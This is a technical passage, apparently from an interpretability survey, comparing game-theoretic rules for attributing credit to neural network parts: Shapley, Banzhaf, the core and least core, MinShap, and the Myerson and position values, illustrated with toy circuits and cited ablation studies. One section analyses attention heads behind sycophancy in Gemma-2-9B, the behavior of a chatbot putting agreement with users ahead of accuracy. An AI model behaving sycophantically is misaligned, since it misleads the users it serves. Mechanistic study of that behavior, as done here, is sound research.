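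Suppose head P scores 1 on its own. Head S adds 0.4 when P is off and subtracts 0.4 when P is on, so the two together score 0.6. The Shapley value of S is its average contribution over the two orders in which the heads can join, (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0, so P gets all 0.6.

A head that did nothing would also get 0, so we can't tell the two apart by their values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of the same failure for inputs, where an input relevant to the prediction gets a value of 0. Averaging the absolute values of the contributions would fix this for S by giving it 0.4, but would violate additivity.

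A Shapley value is an average, so a value of zero does not mean that every marginal contribution was zero. Many studies publish a ranking of components by Shapley value, and such a ranking would place S among the idle heads. Reporting the spread of the marginal contributions would solve much of this problem.

### The argument against efficiency

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, blame efficiency for results like these. Their argument has six steps:

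1. The interaction between players i and j, given a coalition T, is the change in i's marginal contribution when j joins: v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).
2. The Shapley value of i equals its add-one-in score plus a weighted sum of its interactions with all the other players. Negative interactions therefore lower it.
3. A game has no negative interactions exactly when it is *convex*, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows.
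4. In a convex game, rational players would all join, and no group could do better on its own than its members do with their Shapley values. It is then reasonable to divide exactly v(N).
5. Neural networks are not convex. They contain operations that pick out a maximum or level off at high inputs, so parts with overlapping roles interact negatively.
6. Efficiency still holds the total at v(N), so parts that could do a lot for the score get too little.

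They conclude that a value for such games should give up efficiency. Their rule, *Aggregated Positive Interactions* (API), uses the formula in step 2 but counts every negative interaction as zero.

Their main example has eight players in two groups. Each player has a number, and each group adds to the score the largest number among its players who are present. The numbers are 1, 1, 1 and 4 in one group and 6, 6, 6 and 7 in the other. The Shapley value gives the player with the 7 only 2.5, less than the 3.25 it gives the player with the 4. API gives these two players 7 and 4 respectively, but its values for all eight players add up to 32, while the eight players together score 11.

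Steps 1 to 3 are a definition and two theorems, and step 5 is plausible. Steps 4 and 6 are weaker. Attention heads don't decide whether to join a coalition, so the rational-player defense of efficiency doesn't apply to them. Researchers want efficiency simply because they have a score of 11 to account for. It also isn't obvious that 2.5 is too little. Removing the player with the 7 lowers the score by only 1, because a 6 replaces the 7, while removing the player with the 4 lowers it by 3.

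API also doesn't fix most of the problems above. A chain has no negative interactions, so the shares are still 1/(m + 1). With k backups, A still gets k/(k + 1) and each backup gets 1/(k + 1), so adding a backup still changes every share. In the suppression example, P gets 1 and S gets 0.4, which makes S look helpful although the full network would score 0.4 higher without it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding negative interactions can misrepresent a player when drops in the output matter. Their rule also breaks additivity, because an interaction that is negative on one prompt can no longer offset a positive one on another.

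When they added image patches in order of their API values, they reproduced a classifier's output after 203 of 400 patches on average, compared with 282 for sampled Shapley values. Like the removal tests of filters and heads, this checks only the ranking of the patches, not the share of credit each one receives.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models contain both backups and suppressors. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each layer's direct effect on the most likely next token and compared it with the effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect implied. They had expected it to do at least as much, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. When they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed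 more, and late MLP layers, which normally suppress the top token, suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, which counts against Wang and colleagues' guess that backup heads come from dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads on ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. They found that such repair was common in later layers but incomplete. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect. LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits, may account for 30 percent of the repair. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. Two heads can therefore interact in the game even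 if neither uses the other's output.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues propose that a part that seems to compensate was already opposing the ablated component, and that the ablation removes that opposition. They asked four models true-or-false questions and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of ablating these neurons, they lowered their signal in steps, past neutral to the value for the opposite answer. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly. They call 52 of these *counterweights* because their response opposed the signal. When the change was strong enough, counterweights that had opposed the verdict began to support it, just as S does when P is off.

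On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. If this is right, backup and suppression are often the same pattern seen from two sides. The evidence outside IOI comes from a single task, and from directions chosen for the words they promote or suppress, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for networks in general. A Shapley value couldn't settle this, because a game records only the score with each component on or off.

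Suppressors and other parts can also compensate for an ablation at the same time. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to retrieve the right name in IOI sentences. The network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 logits of this, changes in the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and rescaling for the rest.

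Gupta and colleagues then removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits from Pythia models of different sizes. The model with 410 million parameters ended up slightly better, while the one with 12 billion lost 0.38 logits. The large model's loss grew when they prevented its backups from responding, so those backups had still been helping. Heads with equal direct effects can therefore have very different marginal contributions in a small model and a large one.

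Size doesn't always have that effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five clearest induction heads in each of several models destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the models' gain from induction, with the smallest loss in GPT-2 large. Spare heads can also disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports on ablating two heads of the tiny Pythia-14M. At step 2,000, ablating both did far more harm than ablating either alone, but by the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much harm as ablating both.

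### Pairs of sycophancy heads

A quick way to look for interactions is to ablate several components together and compare the damage with the total from ablating each one separately. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend this check in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. They add that if the two figures match, there may be no interactions, or the interactions may cancel out.

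Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, applied the check to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to play several agreeable characters in 948 situations. The pairs below are for a character who agrees in order to keep relations warm. Damage here is KL divergence, a measure of how much the next-token probabilities change.

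| Heads | Damage together | Sum of separate damages | Ratio | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | synergistic |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | redundant |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | redundant |

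The definitions used here imply nearly the reverse of Jain and colleagues' interpretation, which treats a ratio above 1 as cooperation and a ratio below 1 as a sign that the heads can substitute for each other. Ablating substitutes together does more damage than ablating them separately. In the toy circuit, ablating B or C alone does no damage, but ablating both destroys the answer. If two heads are both necessary, ablating one destroys the answer and ablating the other adds no damage, which gives a ratio of 1/2. Heads 22.9, 22.3 and 26.6 therefore look more like substitutes than partners.

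The three low ratios don't fit cooperation either. A ratio below 1/2 means ablating both heads does less damage than ablating the more important one alone, so ablating the other head must undo some of that damage. This suggests the heads have opposing effects, as in the suppression pattern.

Even that reading may go too far, because KL divergence has no sign. It measures how far the output moves, but not whether it becomes more sycophantic. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the movement. Two equally strong heads that don't interact would therefore have a ratio near 2 if they pushed the output the same way, and near 0 if they pushed it in opposite directions. All six ratios lie between these limits. A signed score, like the logit difference in the IOI task, would help distinguish heads that interact from heads that merely push the output the same way.

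A few single ablations can predict little about the effect of ablating larger groups. Ablating six priority heads together caused damage of 0.006, less than ablating the pair 22.9 and 22.3. Ablating the top ten caused damage of 0.070, close to the sum of their separate damages (0.072).

### Properties to ask for

These cases suggest four properties that one might want from a value for wired parts, besides or instead of the Shapley axioms:

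- Splitting a part should not change the shares of the others. If a researcher divides one player into two pieces that work only together, the pieces should split the old share. No rule that sees only v can do this for chains and also satisfy efficiency and symmetry, because the pieces look exactly like every other link. It would need to know which pieces belong together.
- Adding a spare should not change the shares of components outside the group of substitutes. Someone who wants to prune the network may not want this property, since for them replaceability is the point.
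- The value should respect the order of computation, so that B's credit doesn't depend on cases in which B reads a stand-in for A's output. In a chain, v contains no trace of this order, so the rule needs the wiring as a separate input.
- Interactions should be visible. A reader should be able to tell a head that helps and harms in equal measure from one that does nothing, which usually takes more than one number per component. MacLeod and colleagues warn that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming that they are zero.

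## The Banzhaf value, the least core and other rules without a graph

A rule that uses only v(S), and not how the parts are connected, can still differ from the Shapley value by giving up one of its axioms. The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency, and the least core gives up additivity. Researchers have tested both mainly on training data and model inputs, and the results don't always transfer to the parts of a network.

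### The Banzhaf value

To compute a component's Banzhaf value, flip a fair coin for every other component to decide whether it is on, and average the component's marginal contribution over all possible outcomes. Every coalition of the other players then counts equally, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size:

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S without i.

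Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, trace the Banzhaf value to Lionel Penrose in 1946. John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964 while studying the power of voters.

In the toy circuit, A adds 1 unless B and C are both off, which happens in one case out of four, so its value is 3/4. B adds 1 only when A is on and C is off, so it gets 1/4, and so does C. The values (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) add up to 5/4, although the circuit scores only 1.

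The excess arises because v isn't linear, and Banzhaf values are the slopes of the linear formula that best fits it over all coalitions, in the least-squares sense. For the toy circuit, the formula starts at −1/4 and adds 3/4 if A is on and 1/4 for each of B and C that is on. It predicts the full circuit's score of 1 correctly, but it predicts −1/4 when everything is off, where the true score is 0. The values add up to the rise in the prediction between those two cases, which is 5/4. In a chain of three necessary parts, the total is too low. Each part gets 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the score unassigned.

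Without efficiency, a researcher can't say that a head accounts for 30 percent of a logit difference. Rescaling the values to add up to 1, here (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), restores efficiency but breaks additivity, because the scaling factor changes from prompt to prompt. Wang and Jia repeat an argument that the lack of efficiency matters little in machine learning, where scores aren't money and many applications need only a ranking. That is fair for pruning, but not for explaining where the 3.56 logits of the IOI task come from.

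In return, the Banzhaf value handles splitting better than the Shapley value does. When one player is split into two pieces, their Banzhaf values add up to the original player's value, because averaging over whether each piece is on or off leaves only the effect of adding both. In a chain of two links, each link gets 1/2. If one link is split, all three parts get 1/4, so the two pieces still total 1/2, whereas their Shapley values would total 2/3. However, the unsplit link's Banzhaf value still falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

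### Semivalues

The Banzhaf and Shapley values belong to a family called *semivalues*, which satisfy all the Shapley axioms except possibly efficiency. Every semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, add the condition that adding a player who contributes nothing must not change anyone else's value. Under this condition, every semivalue is a mixture of *weighted Banzhaf values*, each of which averages a player's marginal contribution when every other player is independently turned on with probability w. In the toy circuit, A gets 2w − w², and B and C get w − w² each.

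| Chance w that each other head is on | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (add-one-in) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 7/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 13/16 |
| 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 3/4 | 15/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 21/16 |
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all w (Shapley) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The choice of w determines how damaged the network is when we test a component. Keeping each component with probability one half, as the Banzhaf value does, seems a poor choice for large networks. Inception-v3 breaks down once about 10 percent of its filters are missing, so with half of them removed, nearly every marginal contribution would be zero and the ranking would be mostly noise. *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (2023) treats neurons as players and replaces the Banzhaf value with a version that samples coalitions unevenly. Held and Yang's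 cut-off estimator for attention heads also favors large coalitions, though it isn't strictly a semivalue, because adding an idle head can change the other heads' values.

### Robustness to noisy scores

In Wang and Jia's game, the players are training examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Training is random, so the same S gives a different score each time. They computed values for a set of small photographs in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

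To explain this, they define a *safety margin*, which is the smallest change to the list of all 2ⁿ coalition scores, measured as a distance, that can reverse the order of two clearly different players. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin among semivalues. With ten players, their formulas give a Shapley margin 5.8 times the leave-one-out margin and a Banzhaf margin 16 times the leave-one-out margin. Noise does the most damage in the scores that a rule weights most heavily. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on two scores per player, while the Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly.

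This guarantee covers the worst possible noise, which real noise may not resemble. Li and Yu found that other values of w often gave more consistent rankings. In their model of noise, the best w is 1/2 only if large and small coalitions have equally noisy scores. Stable rankings also aren't always useful. In Wang and Jia's own comparison of seven rules for finding mislabeled examples, the Banzhaf value came first on six of 13 datasets.

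The theorem applies to any v, including one computed by ablation, but two of its premises fit network components poorly. The first concerns noise. With the prompts and stand-ins fixed, ablating the same heads gives the same score every time, apart from rounding. Scores do depend on the choice of prompts, but every coalition normally runs on the same prompts, so the errors tend to be correlated. Adding prompts also takes far less compute than retraining models. Aghilar and colleagues repeated their ten-head game on five samples of prompts and report that even the ranking by add-one-in effects stayed the same.

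The guarantee's other premise is that the two players are clearly different. Wang and Jia define this as one adding more than the other, on average, at every coalition size. Heads A and B fail this condition because both score 0 alone, so the guarantee doesn't cover the toy circuit. In Inception-v3, most pairs of filters would fail it at nearly every size. Robustness to noise is therefore a weak reason to prefer the Banzhaf value for components.

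A change of score, say from accuracy to a logit difference, may be a more realistic threat to a ranking of components. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports that Banzhaf rankings of training examples changed less than Shapley rankings when the score changed. On one dataset, this was because different scores agreed most on middle-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. The Banzhaf value would also lose this advantage in a network that stops working when half its parts are removed.

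### The core

The core comes from a different idea, that no group should receive less than it can achieve without the others. A division x is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and every coalition S gets at least v(S) in total. (If v(∅) isn't zero, subtract it from every score first.)

In the toy circuit, A and B score 1 together, so their shares must add up to at least 1, which leaves nothing for C. The same reasoning applied to A and C leaves nothing for B. The core is therefore the single point (1, 0, 0). A gets everything because it is a veto player, meaning that every coalition without it scores 0.

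Component i's share in the core cannot exceed its leave-one-out score, because the other components must together receive at least v(N without i), leaving only the rest of v(N) for i. The core is therefore a reasonable way to identify indispensable components, since any component the network can replace gets nothing.

The core is a poor measure of which parts produce a behavior. B may write the answer on every prompt and still get zero because C could have written it instead. The same limit applies to groups. In the IOI task, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, so any division in the core would give these heads at most 5 percent of the logit difference, although they normally write the name.

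In a chain, every part can veto, so the core excludes only divisions with negative shares. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) treats input features as the players and proposes reporting the range of shares the core allows each one. In a model of mobile phone prices, customer ratings could receive anything from 30 to 63 percent of the variance in the predictions while every group of features still received at least its value under v. For a chain, each range would run from 0 to 1, which would at least show that v doesn't determine the shares.

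### When the core is empty

If A is always on and only B and C are players, each scores 1 alone. A core allocation would have to give each of them at least 1, but there is only 1 to divide, so the core is empty. Redundancy has this effect because several coalitions can each reach the full score, and each would then have to receive all of it. The full toy circuit has a nonempty core only because every successful coalition needs A. If A had a backup too, that core would also be empty.

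In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the exact condition for the core to be empty. Their test assigns each coalition a weight of zero or more, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing it add up to 1. The core is empty exactly when some choice of weights makes the weighted sum of the coalitions' scores exceed v(N). For example, if any two of three heads are enough for a score of 1, then v(N) is 1, but giving each pair a weight of 1/2 makes the sum 3/2. The core is therefore empty, even though no two successful coalitions are disjoint. Suppression can also empty the core. If head P scores 1 alone and its suppressor S scores 0.4 alone, a core allocation would have to give them at least 1.4 in total, but together they score only 0.6.

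The *least core* relaxes the demand by allowing every coalition to fall short by up to ε, where ε is the smallest value for which such a division exists. For B and C alone, ε is 1/2 and each head gets 1/2. The least core may still contain many divisions. The *nucleolus* is the single one found by making the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

Delbianco and Tohmé prove that the nucleolus equals the Shapley value whenever every group of three or more players has a dividend of zero. The nucleolus therefore gives P 0.6 and S zero, hiding the suppressor as the Shapley value does. In the toy circuit, the nucleolus (1, 0, 0) can differ from the Shapley value (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) because ABC has a dividend of −1.

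They also computed the values of all 32,768 coalitions of 15 input features in a model that forecasts retail orders. The core was empty, and every division left some coalition short by at least 61 percent of the total. One likely reason is that unit price, unit cost and margin carry overlapping information, since any two determine the third. Margin's share was −0.197 under the nucleolus and −0.011 under the Shapley value. The model had no skill at predicting new orders, so these figures describe only its internal logic.

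The *egalitarian least core* also chooses one division, the least-core division with the smallest sum of squares. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) shows that this rule keeps efficiency and equal treatment and gives up only linearity, the general form of additivity. Losing linearity matters for components because averaging the divisions for each prompt can give a different result from dividing the average score. Suppose only head B can finish head A's work on half the prompts, and only head C can on the other half. The rule gives A, B and C (1/2, 1/2, 0) on the first half and (1/2, 0, 1/2) on the second, which average to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Applied to the average score, it gives each head 1/3.

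### Least-core attribution for images

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) compares the least core with the Shapley value on image classifiers. The players are patches of the image, not parts of the network. The paper studies *contextual distractors*, regions that lower the score of the correct class when the rest of the image is visible but may raise it when little else is visible. Head S behaves the same way, as it helps only when P is off.

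A semivalue averages a region's contribution over cases where little of the image is visible and cases where most of it is, so it can give a distractor a high value. In the least core, a region's share can't exceed its leave-one-out score plus ε. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that if a distractor's average contribution falls steadily as more of the image becomes visible, and falls by enough relative to ε, a semivalue gives it a higher value than any division in the least core does.

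In a controlled test, they trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 to recognize dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog picture and 30 percent of the cat pictures, then measured the marker's share of the "cat" score. They also looked for natural distractors in ImageNet photographs, such as the fire on a stove, and used other regions found from random boxes as controls.

| Region and network | Least core | Banzhaf | Shapley |
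|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, ResNet-50 (per patch) | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.220 |
| Marker, ViT-B/16 (per patch) | −0.221 | 0.355 | 0.419 |
| Natural distractor, ResNet-50 (whole region) | 1.262 | not reported | 2.338 |
| Natural distractor, ViT-B/16 (whole region) | 1.645 | not reported | 2.177 |
| Control region, ResNet-50 (whole region) | 0.838 | not reported | 0.614 |
| Control region, ViT-B/16 (whole region) | 1.959 | not reported | 1.810 |

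The Shapley value exceeded the least-core share for more than 80 percent of the natural distractors. The order was reversed for the controls, which suggests that the least core doesn't simply give every region less. But Nagarajan and colleagues selected the distractors because they changed from helpful to harmful, so the result shows how the two rules treat such regions, not how common such regions are.

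The least core was also only modestly more stable. On another 100 images, the largest shortfall among the coalitions they sampled averaged 0.58 with the least core and 0.69 with Shapley values. They had fitted the least core to only 4,096 of the 2⁶⁴ coalitions, so its largest shortfall over all coalitions can only be larger. Their companion paper, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), found that such sampling can make harmful players harder to identify, even when it identifies the useful ones well.

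The theorem would apply equally to attention heads that act like distractors, such as head 10.7. But a large ε could make the result useless. For S, the leave-one-out score is −0.4 and ε is 0.4, so the limit on its share is zero, and the least core doesn't reveal the harm.

Removal tests don't settle which rule is better either. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) retrained models after deleting the training examples that each rule ranked highest. In several experiments, deleting the least core's top-ranked examples hurt the models more, but in another, deleting the Shapley value's top-ranked examples did.

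*Hedonic Neurons* (2025) applies the idea of the core to internal parts, but uses it to form groups rather than to divide credit. It sorts the MLP neurons of fine-tuned language models into groups such that no set of neurons would gain by leaving to form a new group. It measures how well a pair of neurons fits together in two ways, one of which compares the effect of ablating both with the effects of ablating each alone.

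### MinShap

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average in the Shapley value with a minimum. A player's score is its smallest marginal contribution to any coalition, and a player with a score of zero is redundant. The aim is to select players rather than divide credit among them.

They tested the method only on input features. In one example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, so X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, but the minimums are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X₃. In simulations with 20 variables, MinShap chose more consistent sets of features than a leave-one-out method, though it missed relevant features when data were scarce.

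MinShap assumes *null monotonicity*, which means that a player that adds nothing to a coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing it. Under this assumption, the minimum is zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the assumption holds for input features under standard conditions. They suggest that it may hold approximately for attention heads and circuits if these work as independent modules, but warn that strong redundancy, interactions or reorganization after an ablation may violate it.

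The toy circuit violates it. A adds nothing to the empty coalition but adds 1 to {B}, so its minimum is 0 even though its leave-one-out score is 1. B and C also have minimums of 0, so the whole circuit would count as redundant under MinShap.

The assumption fails here because the heads that A feeds depend on it, not because of redundancy. If A is always on, B adds 1 to the empty coalition and 0 to {C}, which null monotonicity allows, although MinShap would still discard both heads, as leave-one-out scores would. In the chain of variables, the last one already contains whatever the others could contribute, but the last head in a chain has to recompute its output and is useless without the first. A MinShap score of zero therefore can't distinguish a head that the network could do without from one that only works together with another.

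## Values restricted by a communication graph

MinShap, the core and the semivalues use only v, so they do not depend on which head feeds which. Game theorists designed other rules, which also take a graph of the players, for people who can cooperate only if they can communicate, directly or through others. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) reviews how researchers use these rules to find the most important members of a social network. For a neural network, the nodes of the graph would be the components, with a link wherever one component feeds another.

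### The Myerson value

Roger Myerson proposed the best-known of these rules in 1977, in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*. A coalition counts as connected if any two of its members can reach each other along links without leaving the coalition. Any other coalition falls into several connected pieces that can't coordinate, so Myerson gives it only the sum of what the pieces achieve separately:

v^G(S) = Σ v(C), summed over the connected pieces C of S.

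The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this *graph-restricted game*. The formula assumes v(∅) = 0, so any baseline has to be subtracted first, or the sum will include it once for every piece.

Two axioms uniquely determine the Myerson value. *Component efficiency* requires that the shares of the players in each connected piece of the whole graph add up to what that piece achieves on its own. ("Component" here means such a piece, not a part of the neural network.) *Fairness* requires that removing a link change the shares of the two players it joins by the same amount.

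The proof that only one rule satisfies both component efficiency and fairness is by induction on the number of links. With no links, each player i is its own component and gets v({i}). When a link between i and j is added, fairness keeps the difference between their shares the same, so the smaller graph determines that difference. This holds for every link, which fixes the differences between all the players in a component. Component efficiency fixes their total, so only one set of shares is possible.

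In the toy circuit, the links are A–B and A–C. The only disconnected coalition is BC, whose restricted value is v({B}) + v({C}) = 0. BC already scored 0, so the game is unchanged, and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). If the link A–C is removed, head C gets nothing, and A and B divide the score equally. A drops from 2/3 to 1/2 and C from 1/6 to 0, so both lose 1/6, as fairness requires.

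### When the restriction changes nothing

The toy circuit is an instance of a general rule. If every disconnected coalition's score equals the sum of the scores of its connected components, then v^G(S) = v(S) for every S, so the two games have the same Shapley values.

González-Arangüena, Manuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Value for Directed Communication Situations*, write the restricted game v^G as a sum of the original game's Harsanyi dividends, in which a group's dividend counts toward v^G(S) only if S contains a path between all the members of the group. A disconnected group's dividend therefore counts only once the players that connect it have joined, and never counts if no such players exist. A connected group's dividend counts as soon as all its members have joined. So v^G = v exactly when every disconnected group has a dividend of zero. This holds in the toy circuit, where the only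 nonzero dividends belong to AB, AC and ABC, which are all connected.

The restriction also has no effect on a complete graph, where every pair of players is linked and so no coalition is disconnected. A transformer's graph is nearly complete if every possible effect through the residual stream counts as a link. Two or more heads then form a disconnected coalition only if they are all in the same layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 48,996 disconnected coalitions out of about 2 × 10⁴³. Disconnected coalitions are most common among pairs of heads, where they make up one in 13. The restriction can matter much only if the researcher uses a sparser graph, such as a circuit diagram that keeps only the connections with a measurable effect.

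More fundamentally, the Myerson value may add little here because v already reflects the network's connections. In a game among people, v describes what a group could achieve if its members could all talk to each other, and the graph adds information about who can. In ablation, each coalition's score comes from running the real network, where signals travel only along real connections, so restricting the game to a correct and complete graph doesn't change v. If the restricted game differs from v, the graph must omit some way the components interact.

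The graph restriction is therefore more useful for checking a circuit diagram than for dividing credit. A researcher could run some coalitions that the diagram shows as disconnected and compare each coalition's score with the sum of the scores of its connected pieces. A mismatch would suggest that the diagram is missing an interaction, but matches on a few coalitions wouldn't establish that it is complete.

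### Heads that meet only at the readout

Suppose heads D and E are in the same layer, and a later MLP, which is not a player, produces the answer only if both have written to the residual stream. Then v({D}) = v({E}) = 0 and v({D, E}) = 1, and the Shapley value gives each head 1/2. Neither head feeds the other, so a graph of the heads has no link between them. In the restricted game, the pair is worth 0 + 0 = 0, so both heads get a Myerson value of zero and the score of 1 goes unassigned.

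Redundancy causes the opposite error. If A in the toy circuit is always on and only B and C are players, the network scores 1 with either head or both. B and C have no link between them, so the restricted game values the pair at 2 and gives each head 1, for a total of twice the network's actual score. A player with no links always gets its add-one-in score, whatever it does in combination with other players.

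Adding the readout to the graph solves this, but the shares depend on how the researcher adds it. If the MLP is a player that is ablated like the others, then D, E and the MLP are all necessary and get 1/3 each. If the MLP stays on in every coalition and only serves to connect the heads, D and E are connected whenever both are on, and each gets 1/2 again. It is worse to mix the two by listing the MLP as a player in the graph but never ablating it when measuring v. The MLP then receives 1/3 for connecting D and E, even though it has no effect on any measured score.

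A graph of attention heads can miss many places where the heads' outputs interact, in LayerNorm as well as in the MLPs. The choice of score can also make components interact. If two heads each raise the correct answer's logit by a fixed amount, their effects add when the score is that logit but not when it is accuracy, because raising the logit of an answer that is already correct doesn't increase accuracy.

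### The position value

The position value, which R. Meessen introduced in a 1988 thesis, treats the links between players as the players of a new game, the *link game*. The score of a set of links in this game is the total score of the groups of players that remain connected when all other links are deleted. The position value then splits each link's Shapley value in the link game equally between the players at its two ends. *Marginality and the position value* (Manuel, Ortega and del Pozo, 2022) defines the rule for games in which every player scores 0 alone. In other games, one can subtract the players' individual scores, divide the rest by this rule, and add the individual scores back.

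The lecture slides *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* motivate the rule with three players linked in a row, all of whom are needed for a score of 1. The Myerson value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the middle player nothing extra for connecting the other two. The position value is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), because both links are needed, each is worth 1/2, and the middle player belongs to both.

The toy circuit scores 1 with either link alone or with both. Each link is worth 1/2, so A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each.

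Like the Myerson value, the position value satisfies component efficiency. *A characterization of the position value*, which Marco Slikker published in 2005, replaces fairness with *balanced link contributions*. For A and B, this axiom requires that A's total loss from removing B's links one at a time equal B's total loss from removing A's links one at a time. In the toy circuit, removing B's only link leaves A's value at 1/2, so A loses 0. Removing A–B lowers B's value by 1/4, and removing A–C raises it by 1/4, so B's losses also add up to 0.

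The position value gives A half of the total whatever v is, because every link in this graph has A at one end. With k backups instead of two, A therefore still gets 1/2 and the backups share the other half. This result comes from the shape of the graph, so it doesn't show that the position value handles spares better than the Shapley value does.

The position value also fails the splitting test. If a researcher describes A as two necessary parts, with A₁ feeding A₂ and A₂ feeding B and C, the link between A₁ and A₂ is worth 2/3 and the other two links are worth 1/6 each. B's share falls from 1/4 to 1/12, even though the network has not changed.

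To show how much of a player's share comes from the graph, Manuel and colleagues divide its position value into a part for what the player itself produces and a part for connecting others. The second part is the player's position value in a modified version of v where the player adds nothing but keeps its links. In the toy circuit this part is 0 for A, because B and C score nothing without A's output, so all of A's 1/2 is for production. If A instead added nothing and B and C were both necessary, all of its 1/2 would be for connecting them. Other researchers have divided the Myerson value in the same way, and for components this breakdown seems more informative than either value alone.

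### The Hamiache–Navarro value

Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro's rule, from 2020, replaces fairness with a condition called *associated consistency*. It relies on the *surplus* that a coalition S creates when it works with another player j:

surplus = v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) − v({j}).

The argument behind the rule is that S deserves some of this surplus, since it wouldn't exist without S. The rule uses this idea to build a second game, the *associated game*, from the first:

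1. For each connected coalition S, find its neighbors, meaning the players outside S that have a link to a member of S.
2. Compute the surplus that S creates with each neighbor.
3. Add these surpluses, multiply the total by a small number τ, and add the result to the score of S.
4. Give each disconnected coalition the sum of its pieces' new scores.

A value is associated-consistent if it gives every player the same share in the original game and in the associated game, where coalitions claim part of the surplus they help to create.

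Two further axioms complete the definition. The *inessential game* axiom requires that if every coalition's score is the sum of its members' individual scores, each player's share equal its individual score. The *continuity* axiom requires that if a sequence of games approaches a limit, the players' shares approach their shares in the limit game.

Repeating the four steps, each time on the associated game from the previous round, gives the value. If τ is small enough, the scores converge to those of a *limit game* in which every coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores. Each player's value is its own score in the limit game, because associated consistency keeps the values the same in every round, continuity extends this to the limit, and the inessential game axiom gives each player its own score there. For the toy circuit with τ = 0.1, the scores change as follows.

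| Round | A | B, C (each) | AB, AC (each) | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the first round, A creates a surplus of 1 with B and another of 1 with C, and a tenth of each goes to A. B creates a surplus only with A, its only neighbor, so B gets half as much. The result is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the same as the position value.

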